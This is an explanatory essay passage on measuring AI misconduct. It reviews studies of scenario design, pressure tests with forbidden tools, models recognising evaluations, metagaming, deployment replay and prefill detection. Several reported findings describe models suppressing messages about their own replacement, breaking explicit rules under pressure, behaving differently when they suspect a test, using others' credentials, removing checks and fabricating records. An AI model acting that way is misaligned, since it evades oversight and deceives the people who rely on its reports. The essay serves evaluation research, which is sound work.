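Misconduct is often so rare that researchers struggle to observe it. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), another study from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the first versions of its scenarios typically produced no misconduct, so the researchers edited them until some appeared. Editing scenarios this way is a legitimate way to show that misconduct is possible, but it can mislead researchers who then ask what caused it.

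Suppose researchers tell a model in a test scenario that a newer system will replace it, and the model behaves well. They rewrite the scenario until the model misbehaves. Then they delete the threat of replacement, see less misconduct, and conclude that the model was protecting itself. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis, and it can make a motive appear where there is none.

Luck alone can make a threat seem to cause misconduct. Researchers might test 20 wordings of the scenario, running each 20 times with the threat included. If every wording leads to misconduct in 5% of runs with or without the threat, there is a 79% chance that at least one will produce it in three or more of its runs, or at least 15%. If the researchers choose that wording, delete the threat and run it again, the rate will on average fall back to 5%, and the threat will seem to have at least tripled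 the rate. They could catch this mistake by also rerunning the chosen wording with the threat in place.

Rerunning won't help if the edits work only together with the threat. The researchers tested every edit with the threat present, so the ones they kept may depend on it. For example, a memo may refer to the replacement, or a deadline may be its date. Deleting the threat then leaves the story incomplete, which may reduce the misbehaviour even if the model wasn't misbehaving to avoid replacement.

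A similar problem may affect a result in *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 400 scenarios in which an agent has a harmless task, and they could add or remove a long-term goal (such as self-preservation), pressure, hints and monitoring. Of these factors, an explicit long-term goal had the strongest effect on scheming. But every candidate scenario initially included such a goal and a light hint to pursue it, and the researchers kept only those in which at least one of four models schemed. Because of that selection, we would expect less scheming without the goal even if the goal had no special importance.

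The effect may still be real, because Järviniemi and colleagues also found that stated goals had a large effect, and they took more care to avoid this problem. But it is unclear what Ruan and colleagues measured. They call goals the strongest driver of scheming "propensity", yet by their own definitions a run with an explicit goal tests capability.

### Varying twelve factors at once

Järviniemi and colleagues took two precautions against circular analysis. They tested each edit to a scenario on random combinations of circumstances, instead of only on the combination most likely to cause trouble, and they chose the models for these tests at random. The combinations were still skewed towards ones likely to cause trouble, since 75% included a conflict of goals and half included a threat of replacement, but the researchers don't consider this a major flaw.

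The final 11 environments are based on six underlying scenarios. Each gives the model an opportunity for "unsanctioned behaviour", roughly anything it does on its own that people would disapprove of. In one environment, the model is an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive, and it can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, the model is a security analyst and can fail to escalate an incident in which an AI tried to copy itself to another system.

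Within these environments they varied 12 factors. Six of them are strategic, in that they should matter to an agent that plans how to get what it wants:

- whether the model has a stated goal
- whether its goal conflicts with what people want
- whether it faces replacement or some other threat
- whether somebody will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned act would work
- whether its reasoning is private

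Three of the other six are instructions: to avoid misaligned behaviour, to act independently or consult people, and to reason in a particular way. The remaining three are the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of the tag that marks the model's reasoning.

For each run, a program picked a value for every factor independently of the others. Runs with and without a threat so had, on average, the same mix of goals, instructions and dates, which means a difference in behaviour between them can be attributed to the threat. A few factors didn't fit every environment; the threat, for instance, varied in only seven of the 11. The researchers collected 628,653 runs from 23 models, and a judge model decided whether each run contained the unsanctioned act.

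They then fitted a logistic regression:

P(act | F₁, …, F₁₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

F₁ to F₁₂ are the values of the 12 factors in a run. Each c turns a factor's value into a number, positive if that value makes the act more likely and negative if less likely. Each pairing of a model with an environment has its own intercept b, which sets the starting level. The formula is a concrete version of p(v | π, θ), with 12 features of the context in place of π. The researchers used a Bayesian method, starting with a broad range of plausible values for each number and using the data to narrow it.

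### Odds ratios

The odds of an act are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In this regression the odds are exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)), so changing one factor multiplies the odds by the same amount, called the odds ratio, whatever values the other factors take.

A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both rises of four percentage points, but their odds ratios are very different:

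(0.05 / 0.95) / (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 5.2

(0.54 / 0.46) / (0.50 / 0.50) ≈ 1.2

Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change in the model's behaviour than, say, a rise from 50% to 54%. Percentage points are still the better measure for counting the damage, since either rise adds 40,000 unsanctioned acts over a million tasks.

The regression assumes that effects on the odds multiply. If a goal conflict triples the odds and a threat doubles them, the two together multiply the odds by six, which would raise a rate of 1% to 5.7%. If a threat instead matters only when goals conflict, the regression would estimate a moderate effect of threats everywhere, because it has no term for that combination.

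The researchers checked the fit on a few pairings of models and environments. A regression on the 12 factors and details specific to each environment explained, on average, about half of the variation that the circumstances could account for. In many of these pairings, the 12 factors alone explained much less.

### What the regression found

The first question was how much of the behaviour the strategic factors explain. Let A be the improvement in fit from adding only the strategic factors to a regression with just the intercepts, B the improvement from adding only the others, and C the improvement from adding all 12. The strategic share is

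(A + (C − B)) / 2C

This averages the strategic factors' contribution when they are added first (A) and when they are added last (C − B). If A is 60, B is 50 and C is 100, the share is 55%. Across the 17 models with enough data, strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the explained variation, with most models between 30% and 70%.

Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear what to infer from this number, because it depends on which 12 factors they picked and how prominent they made each one. Threats and goal conflicts often took up several paragraphs, while the signs of whether an act would work tended to be subtler.

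They also compared four groups of models, sorted from least to most capable. The overall importance of strategic factors did not rise or fall with capability. The most consistent trend for a single factor was that more capable models were more sensitive to goal conflict, although individual models varied a lot.

The strongest examples of that trend may be harmless. The effect was largest in the Claude 4.5 models, especially in an environment where a user asks an assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. These models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often held back and asked the user for clarification. The judge counted this as unsanctioned because the email didn't go out in time, but a conscientious human assistant might have done the same. The regression correctly identified what changed the behaviour,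 but not whether the models had a bad reason for it.

The results only weakly support the idea that the models wish to survive. Threats to the model tended to increase unsanctioned behaviour, but less consistently than stated goals and goal conflicts did. When stated goals or goal conflicts had a clear effect, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Whether the act would work made little difference, although it should matter a great deal if a model is trying to save itself. The models may have missed the subtle cues.

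Telling a model to avoid misaligned behaviour, or to act independently, had some of the largest effects in the study. This fits the shutdown experiment, where a sentence about priority changed the outcome completely.

The huge number of runs can make the evidence look broader than it is, because the environments came from only six scenarios. An overall rate of misconduct can also be misleading. GPT-5 misbehaved in only one of the 11 environments, where it had to flag an incorrect automated decision while compiling a review, but it did so in 30% of its runs there. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that some of those failures may come from confusion about the task.

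They also acknowledge that they optimised their environments to bring out unsanctioned behaviour, so the results may not carry over to normal use. Some models visibly suspected they were being tested. Many of the acts were mild, and may be weak evidence of how a model would come to do something seriously harmful. They consider the largest gap to be the lack of an explicit model of how a language model makes decisions. Without one, they can show that a circumstance affects behaviour but can't determine whether the model was scheming.

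### Conduct under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) deliberately puts models under pressure. Agents work on tasks involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or the spread of AI systems, and have two simulated tools that can supposedly finish the job. One tool is dangerous, and the instructions forbid it and explain the harm it would do. The safe tool always returns an error that the agent cannot fix and learns it did not cause, so the agent can finish the task only by using the forbidden tool.

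As long as the agent avoids the forbidden tool, it keeps receiving messages that apply increasing pressure, up to a maximum of 12. There are six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent, offers of power, and assurances that nobody is watching. (Sehwag and colleagues call the last kind "evaluation awareness", a term that usually means a model recognizes it is being tested.) With time pressure, for example, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour, and the sender changes from an automated system to a top executive. Combining 979 scenarios with the six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tasks. A model's score is the percentage of tasks in which it uses the forbidden tool at any point.

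In some runs, the researchers also gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name. For instance, they changed "Force privilege escalation for log access" to "enable direct log access mode", but kept the tool's function and the warnings the same. The table shows the scores of four of the 12 models and the average of all 12.

| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure and harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
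| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Such tests can reveal differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash look the same without pressure, but pressure raises Claude's odds of using the forbidden tool by a factor of about 4 and Gemini's by a factor of about 90. Changing the tool's name hardly affects Gemini 2.0 Flash but nearly quadruples o4-mini's score, which suggests that o4-mini had been relying partly on the alarming name.

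Confusion about the rules seems less likely here than in the shutdown experiment. When the researchers asked directly whether the forbidden tool was allowed, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time. But some of the messages meant to lower the agent's fear of getting caught also suggest that company policy is ambiguous. A model that breaks the rule after such a message may have interpreted it to mean the rule no longer applies.

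The rise from 18.6% to 46.9% is also hard to attribute to pressure alone, because the agents under pressure had many more chances to go wrong. A run with pressure can have 13 stages, including the one before the first message, and a lapse at any stage counts as a lapse for the whole run. If a model had a constant 5% chance of lapsing at each stage, it would lapse in 49% of complete runs even if the messages had no effect. Many lapses did come immediately after a message, including more than 90% of GPT-4o's. Comparing the messages with an equal number of neutral reminders to finish the task would help show whether the pressure in them was responsible.

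Sehwag and colleagues defend their method as a stress test. They say that deadlines and scarce resources are common where agents work, and that the messages don't adapt to the model as a deliberate attack would. This defence is reasonable for each condition separately, but the full combination is much less ordinary. The safe tool never recovers, the forbidden tool always works, and the model receives a dozen increasingly desperate messages. Even the scores without pressure come from tasks in which the safe tool is broken.

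The scores therefore measure a model's disposition to break an explicit rule when following it makes the task impossible, not how often it uses forbidden tools in ordinary work. This disposition matters more when such situations are common. An agent that works overnight with unreliable tools and nobody to ask for help may often face them, and a test in which every tool works would make it look safer than it is.

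## Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

An agent in PropensityBench that repeatedly encounters a broken tool, a forbidden alternative and increasingly desperate messages might reasonably suspect that it is being tested. The benchmark may then measure how the agent behaves when it suspects a test, which could differ from how it behaves in ordinary use.

Evaluation awareness is the recognition that the situation is probably a test. A model can have it without saying so or acting differently because of it. Similarly, a learner driver knows throughout her driving test that she is being tested, but seldom mentions it. She may check her mirrors more than usual, but she would stop at a red light even without an examiner in the car.

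Researchers test whether a model can recognise tests by asking it to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. They also search its reasoning and answers for remarks about tests, to see whether it says when it recognises one. It is harder to establish whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, because researchers have to vary what the model believes about the situation while keeping the task the same.

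### Asking whether it was a test

In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked them which were tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. All the models guessed "test" too often. The question itself made some of them suspect a test, since people rarely ask a chatbot during ordinary work whether it is being evaluated. A good score therefore shows that a model can recognise tests when asked, but not whether it was already considering the possibility.

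In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what lets a model recognise that it is being tested. In their scenarios, a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to deliberately do safety research badly. They used Petri, a tool in which a second model plays the user and simulates the results of tool calls. The simulated results often looked fake, so they built a more realistic imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on top of Petri.

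A model might suspect a test because of the task, such as a request to make its successor less inclined to preserve itself, or because of the environment, such as inconsistent tool results. Souly and colleagues separated these causes with three sets of transcripts. The first came from UK AI Security Institute staff using Claude Code for their work, the second from running the same tasks through the imitation, and the third from running the sabotage scenarios through it. The models then compared transcripts in pairs and picked the one more likely to come from an evaluation.

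When the real and simulated transcripts involved the same tasks, the models were close to chance at telling them apart. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, so much of what they still recognised was probably the task. One flaw in the comparison is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written all the real transcripts, while each model judged simulated transcripts it had written itself. A model could have told the two apart by their author, which would make the simulated environment look less realistic than it was.

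Souly and colleagues argue that a test can represent a model's conduct in real use even if the task makes the model suspicious, provided the same request would make it equally suspicious in use. This holds for a request that is as rare and strange in use as in the test. But a model that received such requests every day for months inside an AI company might stop finding them odd.

Souly and colleagues also counted how often models suggested, without being asked, that they might be in a test. The preview version of Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, and Sonnet 4.5 in 26.5% and 36.3%. These counts depend on which version of a conversation is used, because Petri's evaluator can rewind and try again when the model becomes suspicious. Suppose a model mentions a test in 30% of attempts, and the evaluator rewinds after each mention, up to twice per scenario. Only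 2.7% of the final versions will mention a test, although 30% of the scenarios did at some point. They therefore kept separate counts for the last version, for any version and for the average over versions.

### Recognition without words

A model that never mentions a test may still have registered it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this in the activations of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts that differ in whether the model is talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator", and averaged the difference in activations:

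v = (1/16) Σ [a(x⁺) − a(x⁻)]

Here a(x⁺) is the activation at the last token of the "real user" prompt, and a(x⁻) is the activation at the last token of the matching "evaluator" prompt. They scaled v to length 1 and scored any new prompt x by the dot product a(x) · v. A low score means the activation is closer to the evaluator side along v.

They then scored prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and from MASK, an honesty benchmark. In at least one layer of every model, a random WildChat prompt scored higher than a random MASK prompt more than 70% of the time. Arbitrary directions separated the two sets much less well. That control doesn't rule out that v partly tracks a difference in style between chat and benchmark questions, which a model could encode without encoding whether a prompt is a test.

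The models rarely expressed awareness of being evaluated. A judge model rated their answers to 1,000 MASK prompts from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to the evaluation), and at least 93.9% of each model's answers got 0. The activation score also did not predict which answers would express awareness. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models a random direction predicted at least as well.

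This is weaker evidence of a gap between recognising a test and saying so than it seems. All 1,000 prompts came from a test, so the researchers were ranking tests against each other with a measure designed to separate tests from real use. Nearly all the ratings were also 0, which left little variation to predict. In an experiment on four of the models, Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the evaluator side while the model was writing, and the average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. The direction can therefore produce such remarks, though it may not be their usual cause.

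The distinction exists before post-training. Heidari and colleagues could separate the two kinds of prompt in the base versions of the two Olmo models, whose developers publish every stage of training. Training on sample answers sharpened the separation, and later stages barely changed it.

Evaluators who delete every run in which a model mentions a test cannot assume that the model suspected nothing in the remaining runs. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers currently believe.

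### Which way the results shift

Suppose that a model believes it is in a test in a share q of its runs, misbehaves at rate m₁ when it believes this and at rate m₀ when it doesn't. If tests and real use are otherwise alike, the misconduct rate in tests exceeds the rate in use by

(q_test − q_use)(m₁ − m₀)

Models nearly always suspect a test more often in tests than in use. Whether tests understate or overstate misconduct in use therefore depends on whether that suspicion makes the model behave better or worse. Suppose a model suspects a test in 70% of test runs and 10% of runs in use. If it misbehaves in 2% of runs when it suspects a test and in 12% otherwise, its misconduct rate will be 5% in tests and 11% in use. If the 2% and 12% are reversed, the rate will be 9% in tests and 3% in use.

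Most people worry that a model will behave better in tests than in ordinary use. In September 2025, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research reported training versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about written anti-scheming rules before acting. Covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But OpenAI warned in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that the models' growing ability to recognise evaluations may have confounded these results. Schoen and Nitishinskaya later wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), on OpenAI's alignment research blog, that o3's recognition of alignment tests had affected how often it misbehaved in them. To the extent that recognition made the models behave better, the thirtyfold reduction would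 be smaller in ordinary use.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya prefer to study a wider habit, metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario. In one of their examples, an unfinished version of o3 is told not to use code for a calculation. It considers using code anyway, reflects that somebody might inspect the conversation, and decides to obey. The model could reason this way without believing it was in a test, because companies also monitor real use. An agent that follows rules for this reason is disposed to behave well only where it expects monitoring.

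Metagaming often doesn't change a model's behaviour. While o3 was being trained on difficult tasks, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which it mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one of these tests, a survey about its desire for power, it reasoned increasingly about oversight but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

Some models shift the other way and behave worse in tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's habit of treating a shutdown message as part of the puzzle may be a mild case. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an extreme one. In an August 2026 Anthropic study, Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that reward cheating. The model refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, but it could be made to comply when a prompt said it would be graded and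 the grader was in plain view. The disposition was planted, so the study shows that training can produce a model that behaves worse when graded, but not how common such models are.

### Guessing what the test is for

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in an OpenAI safety test with their behaviour in anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Nobody had trained the models to behave differently in tests. In the test, an agent comes across a warning that it ought to respect, and the study compared this with similar moments in the logs. All six models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs,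 compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

The agents' behaviour seems to depend on what they think the test is for. Overall, they respected the warning in 46.1% of test runs. They did so in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they thought it was about resisting prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or file in the hope that an agent will obey them). The mistake is understandable, because a genuine warning and a malicious instruction are both text that an agent finds while working and that tells it to do something other than its task. An agent determined to resist malicious instructions may therefore ignore genuine warnings too.

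Those percentages alone can't show that the guess caused the behaviour, because clearer warnings might have improved both. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment, in which telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose and telling them an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. This is good evidence that recognising an evaluation had little effect by itself here. The effect of guessing its purpose is less clear, because telling an agent "this tests whether you respect warnings" also hints that it should respect them, and plain instructions also had some of the largest effects in Järviniemi and colleagues' experiments.

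The gap between test and use may also arise because the test cases only roughly matched the real ones. If the test's warnings were harder to interpret, every model would do worse on the test, even if none detected that it was a test. The sample was also small, with six models from one company.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, concludes from this study that the test is useful for comparing models but gives a poor estimate of how often an agent will ignore a warning in production. Models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, but models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production. A company could therefore use the scores to choose between two models, but it could be badly wrong if it multiplied a score by next month's number of tasks to predict how many warnings a model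 would ignore.

### Replaying real conversations

One way round the problem is to build the test from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this before it releases a model:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply.
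3. Search the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, then have a judge model count the familiar ones.
4. Treat the resulting rates as forecasts, and apply the same judge to real conversations after the release.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested this method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misconduct. It measured a forecast's error as max(f/r, r/f), where f is the forecast rate and r the real one, so a forecast of twice or half the real rate has an error of 2. The median error was 1.5. The table gives four of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, with the real rates before and after its release, all per 100,000 replies.

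| | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but it tripled.

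Williams and colleagues traced such errors by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference from its real rates had to come from the simulation. Most of the large errors did. If the simulation had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5, compared with the error of 21 for calculator hacking.

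How useful the forecasts are depends on the alternative. OpenAI's usual test consists of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When a misconduct rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. The simulation did less well against a simpler method, which assumes that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate than this method over all 20 kinds of misconduct. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least the same factor, but a forecast of no change is wrong by definition in those cases, and nobody knows before a release which cases they will be.

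The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also not made entirely in advance. Williams and colleagues registered one set before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set six weeks later, before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

### Does the replay look like a test?

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with replays of them and with six groups of conventional tests, using three measures of awareness.

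| | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.89–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.80% |
| Metagaming in the reasoning | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.03% |

The researchers showed finished transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it to classify them as tests or real use. In the top row, the figure for conventional tests is 99.72%, a plain average over the six groups of tests. The figure is based on the copy's classifications, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-5.2 believed it was being tested. The copy relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

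The rows therefore differ in whether they measure the ability to recognise a test or the tendency to mention it. On SWE-Bench, a collection of programming problems, the copy classified every transcript as a test, while GPT-5.2's own reasoning never mentioned an alignment test. That reasoning did contain metagaming in 29% of runs, perhaps because a programmer who expects hidden checks has good reason to think about them.

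Agents are harder to replay than chats because their next step depends on files, websites and other tools that have changed since. Giving an unreleased model live access to those tools would risk the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools for about 120,000 recorded runs by OpenAI's staff. When a model was shown a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real, it at first chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the model simulating the tools could consult the original run, a copy of the code from the time, a store of past tool results and read-only network services.

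### Rare failures and new uses

A replay can only reveal failures that occur in the conversations it replays. If a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing a case. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service that handles a hundred million messages a day would have 500 failures daily.

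Old conversations also can't show what people will do with a new model's abilities. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained to work on its own for long periods. When staff began to use it, it failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. Nobody had asked earlier models for work of that length, so their logs could hardly have contained the situations in which the new model failed. Usage also changes without new abilities. Williams and colleagues found that misconduct rates often varied more within the life of one model than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to system prompts may account for some of this.

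The main experiments covered a limited part of OpenAI's own traffic, excluding business customers, conversations with attached files and people who don't let the company use their data. They regenerated one reply at a time, so they show how a model responds at one point in a conversation better than how it would shape the conversation over many turns. Detecting several kinds of misconduct, such as deceiving the user about tools, also requires a judge that can read the model's reasoning and a model that reasons openly.

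In its December account, OpenAI treats observation of real use as one of three sources of evidence, alongside fixed tests and auditing agents. The auditing agents are AI agents with a large computing budget that search for ways to make a model misbehave. Infobae reports that they found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks in their way, or fabricated records without telling the user. These agents can find failures too rare to show up reliably in a random sample. Like the red teams that Voudouris and colleagues criticise, they can show that a failure is possible but give little evidence of how often it happens.

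Outsiders lack OpenAI's logs. Replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 gave an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance, but an outside auditor would not want to block a release based on it. Outsiders can also be given access to the company. In November 2026, the research organisation Transluce announced in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff would spend six weeks inside OpenAI examining how well the company's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour.

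### Words put into a model's mouth

In a replay, an older model wrote the assistant's earlier turns, but the new model receives them as its own. Researchers create the same situation on purpose to study rare misconduct, such as sabotage. They write the beginning of the sabotage themselves, insert it into the record as the model's earlier output, and see whether the model continues it. The inserted text is called a prefill. Comparing GPT-5.2 with its own replayed conversations can't show whether a model detects a prefill, because GPT-5.2 really did write the earlier replies in those conversations.

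Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how well models can tell when words attributed to them aren't their own. A model that refuses to continue a plot to seize power may have noticed that it didn't write the words, or it may object to the plot. To avoid this ambiguity, they used harmless preferences, such as preferring indie games to blockbusters. They generated 1,527 questions about such preferences and kept those on which a model gave the same answer to all seven rewordings. Then they inserted text arguing for either the model's usual option or the other one. The text could be part of the model's reasoning, the opening of its answer, or an entire earlier reply.

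The researchers recorded two outcomes, detection and resistance. A model detects an insertion if, when asked, it says that somebody else wrote some of its earlier text. It resists if it moves back towards its usual answer, with or without saying why. When the inserted text opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of insertions, depending on where the text was, and it never disowned text it had written. With the strongest prompting the researchers tried, it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning.

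Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated across models and conditions (correlation 0.08). When the inserted text opened its answer, Opus 4.5 most often departed from the simple pattern of resisting insertions it detected and accepting those it didn't by detecting the insertion but going along with it, which it did in 28% of cases. When the insertion was an entire earlier reply, it returned to its own preference without detecting the insertion in 28% of cases. Further experiments suggested that detection and resistance were nearly unrelated because a mismatch of style mainly affected whether models detected the insertion, while a mismatch of preference mainly affected whether they resisted it.

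Tests that start from a prewritten transcript are less reliable if the model notices that it didn't write the earlier turns. In one such test, those turns showed the assistant doing something seriously wrong, and the test measured whether the model would continue. Asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 said in 88% of cases that the earlier turns were not its own. If it stopped the misconduct because it noticed this, the result is weak evidence of what it would do partway through its own misconduct, and developers may overestimate how well it would behave. If it noticed and continued anyway, the result is also hard to interpret, because it may have been playing along.

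The 88% does not measure detection, because researchers have no examples of Opus 4.5 committing such acts unprompted and so can't check whether it would disown those too. Wang and colleagues found reasons for doubt in records of ordinary programming work. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own when it had succeeded, whoever had done it. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work. In some records, the testing software had inserted hidden formatting tags, and removing them changed the models' answers considerably.

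When a model stops a course of action begun in inserted turns and denies having written them, an evaluator can partly test the denial by mixing in identically formatted transcripts that the model did write. If the model denies writing those just as often, its denials are not evidence of who wrote a transcript. If it denies writing only the inserted ones, it can distinguish the two when asked. The evaluator still has to find out whether that is why it stopped, for example by rewriting the inserted turns in the model's own style and checking whether it then continues.

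## Stories, essays and other written documents

Models have recognisable habits of phrasing, so evaluators can rewrite text in a model's own style. Models also add other things to the prose a user requests, and some of these are more informative than the phrasing.

Suppose a user asks for a detective story about a murdered baker in Lisbon. The text that comes back has four layers:

- Requested content: the story takes place in Lisbon, and the baker is dead.
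- Genre convention: a detective unmasks the killer near the end, as detectives usually do.
- Recurring style: the story is full of dashes, and every scene ends with a short, solemn sentence. The same model's emails and recipes have the same habits.
- Choices the request left open: the killer is the baker's brother, and the widow forgives him.

Suppose a user asks for a detective story set in Lisbon. The model writes one in which the detective solves the case and a widow forgives, and it uses dashes throughout. Any model that follows instructions would have set the story in Lisbon, and nearly any would have had the detective solve the case. The dashes may distinguish this model from others, but they only show a disposition to use dashes. The widow's forgiveness is the best evidence of a disposition because neither the user nor the genre called for it. If the model keeps choosing forgiveness,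 the most likely explanation is a tendency in its weights.

If a model writes one story in which a widow forgives, that ending could be chance, because every story has to end somehow. Suppose a model with no leaning toward forgiveness would end 20% of stories like this one with forgiveness, and a model with a strong leaning would end 80% that way. One ending with forgiveness then multiplies the odds of a strong leaning by 4, and five in a row, from separate conversations, multiply them by 4⁵, or 1,024. This calculation works only if the observer decides what counts as forgiveness before reading the stories.

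### Always making peace

If a model asked for "a story" repeatedly ends with a reconciliation, that suggests a leaning towards reconciliation. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. Each prompt asked for a 1,500-word "potential" story of one nationality, such as American, Norwegian or Ghanaian. In nearly all of the 11,800 stories, someone in a small town or village settles a minor conflict by reviving a tradition and bringing the community together. In one Ghanaian story, the young people have become absorbed in their phones, so the protagonist organises a festival and teaches everyone the old dances.

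The user requested only a length and a nationality, though asking for a "Norwegian story" may itself suggest folklore and heritage. Genre is harder to rule out as an explanation. Rettberg and Wigers compare the plots to Hallmark films, sentimental American television films that were highly uniform long before AI. Reconciliation is a convention of these films, so we can infer little about a writer from its presence in one. But the user didn't ask for a Hallmark film, and when a request leaves the genre open, the model's choice of genre can also show a disposition.

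Other models also lean towards positive stories. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) found that 14.6% of human stories were about a gradual decline, compared with 1.3% of GPT-4's. Stories that fall, rise and fall again made up 9.3% of the human stories and 1.7% of GPT-4's. The paper suggests that training on human feedback pushed GPT-4 towards a positive tone. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that relationships between characters were also markedly more positive in models' stories than in people's.

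The evidence supports only the claim that gpt-4o-mini tends to write reconciliations when it invents a story and nobody specifies the ending. It doesn't show that the model would urge a user to forgive a violent brother. An evaluator could test that by asking for advice about family quarrels in which forgiveness is sometimes unwise. They could also request a story with a bleak ending. If the family still reconciles, the tendency is strong enough to override an instruction.

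### Choosing from a fixed list

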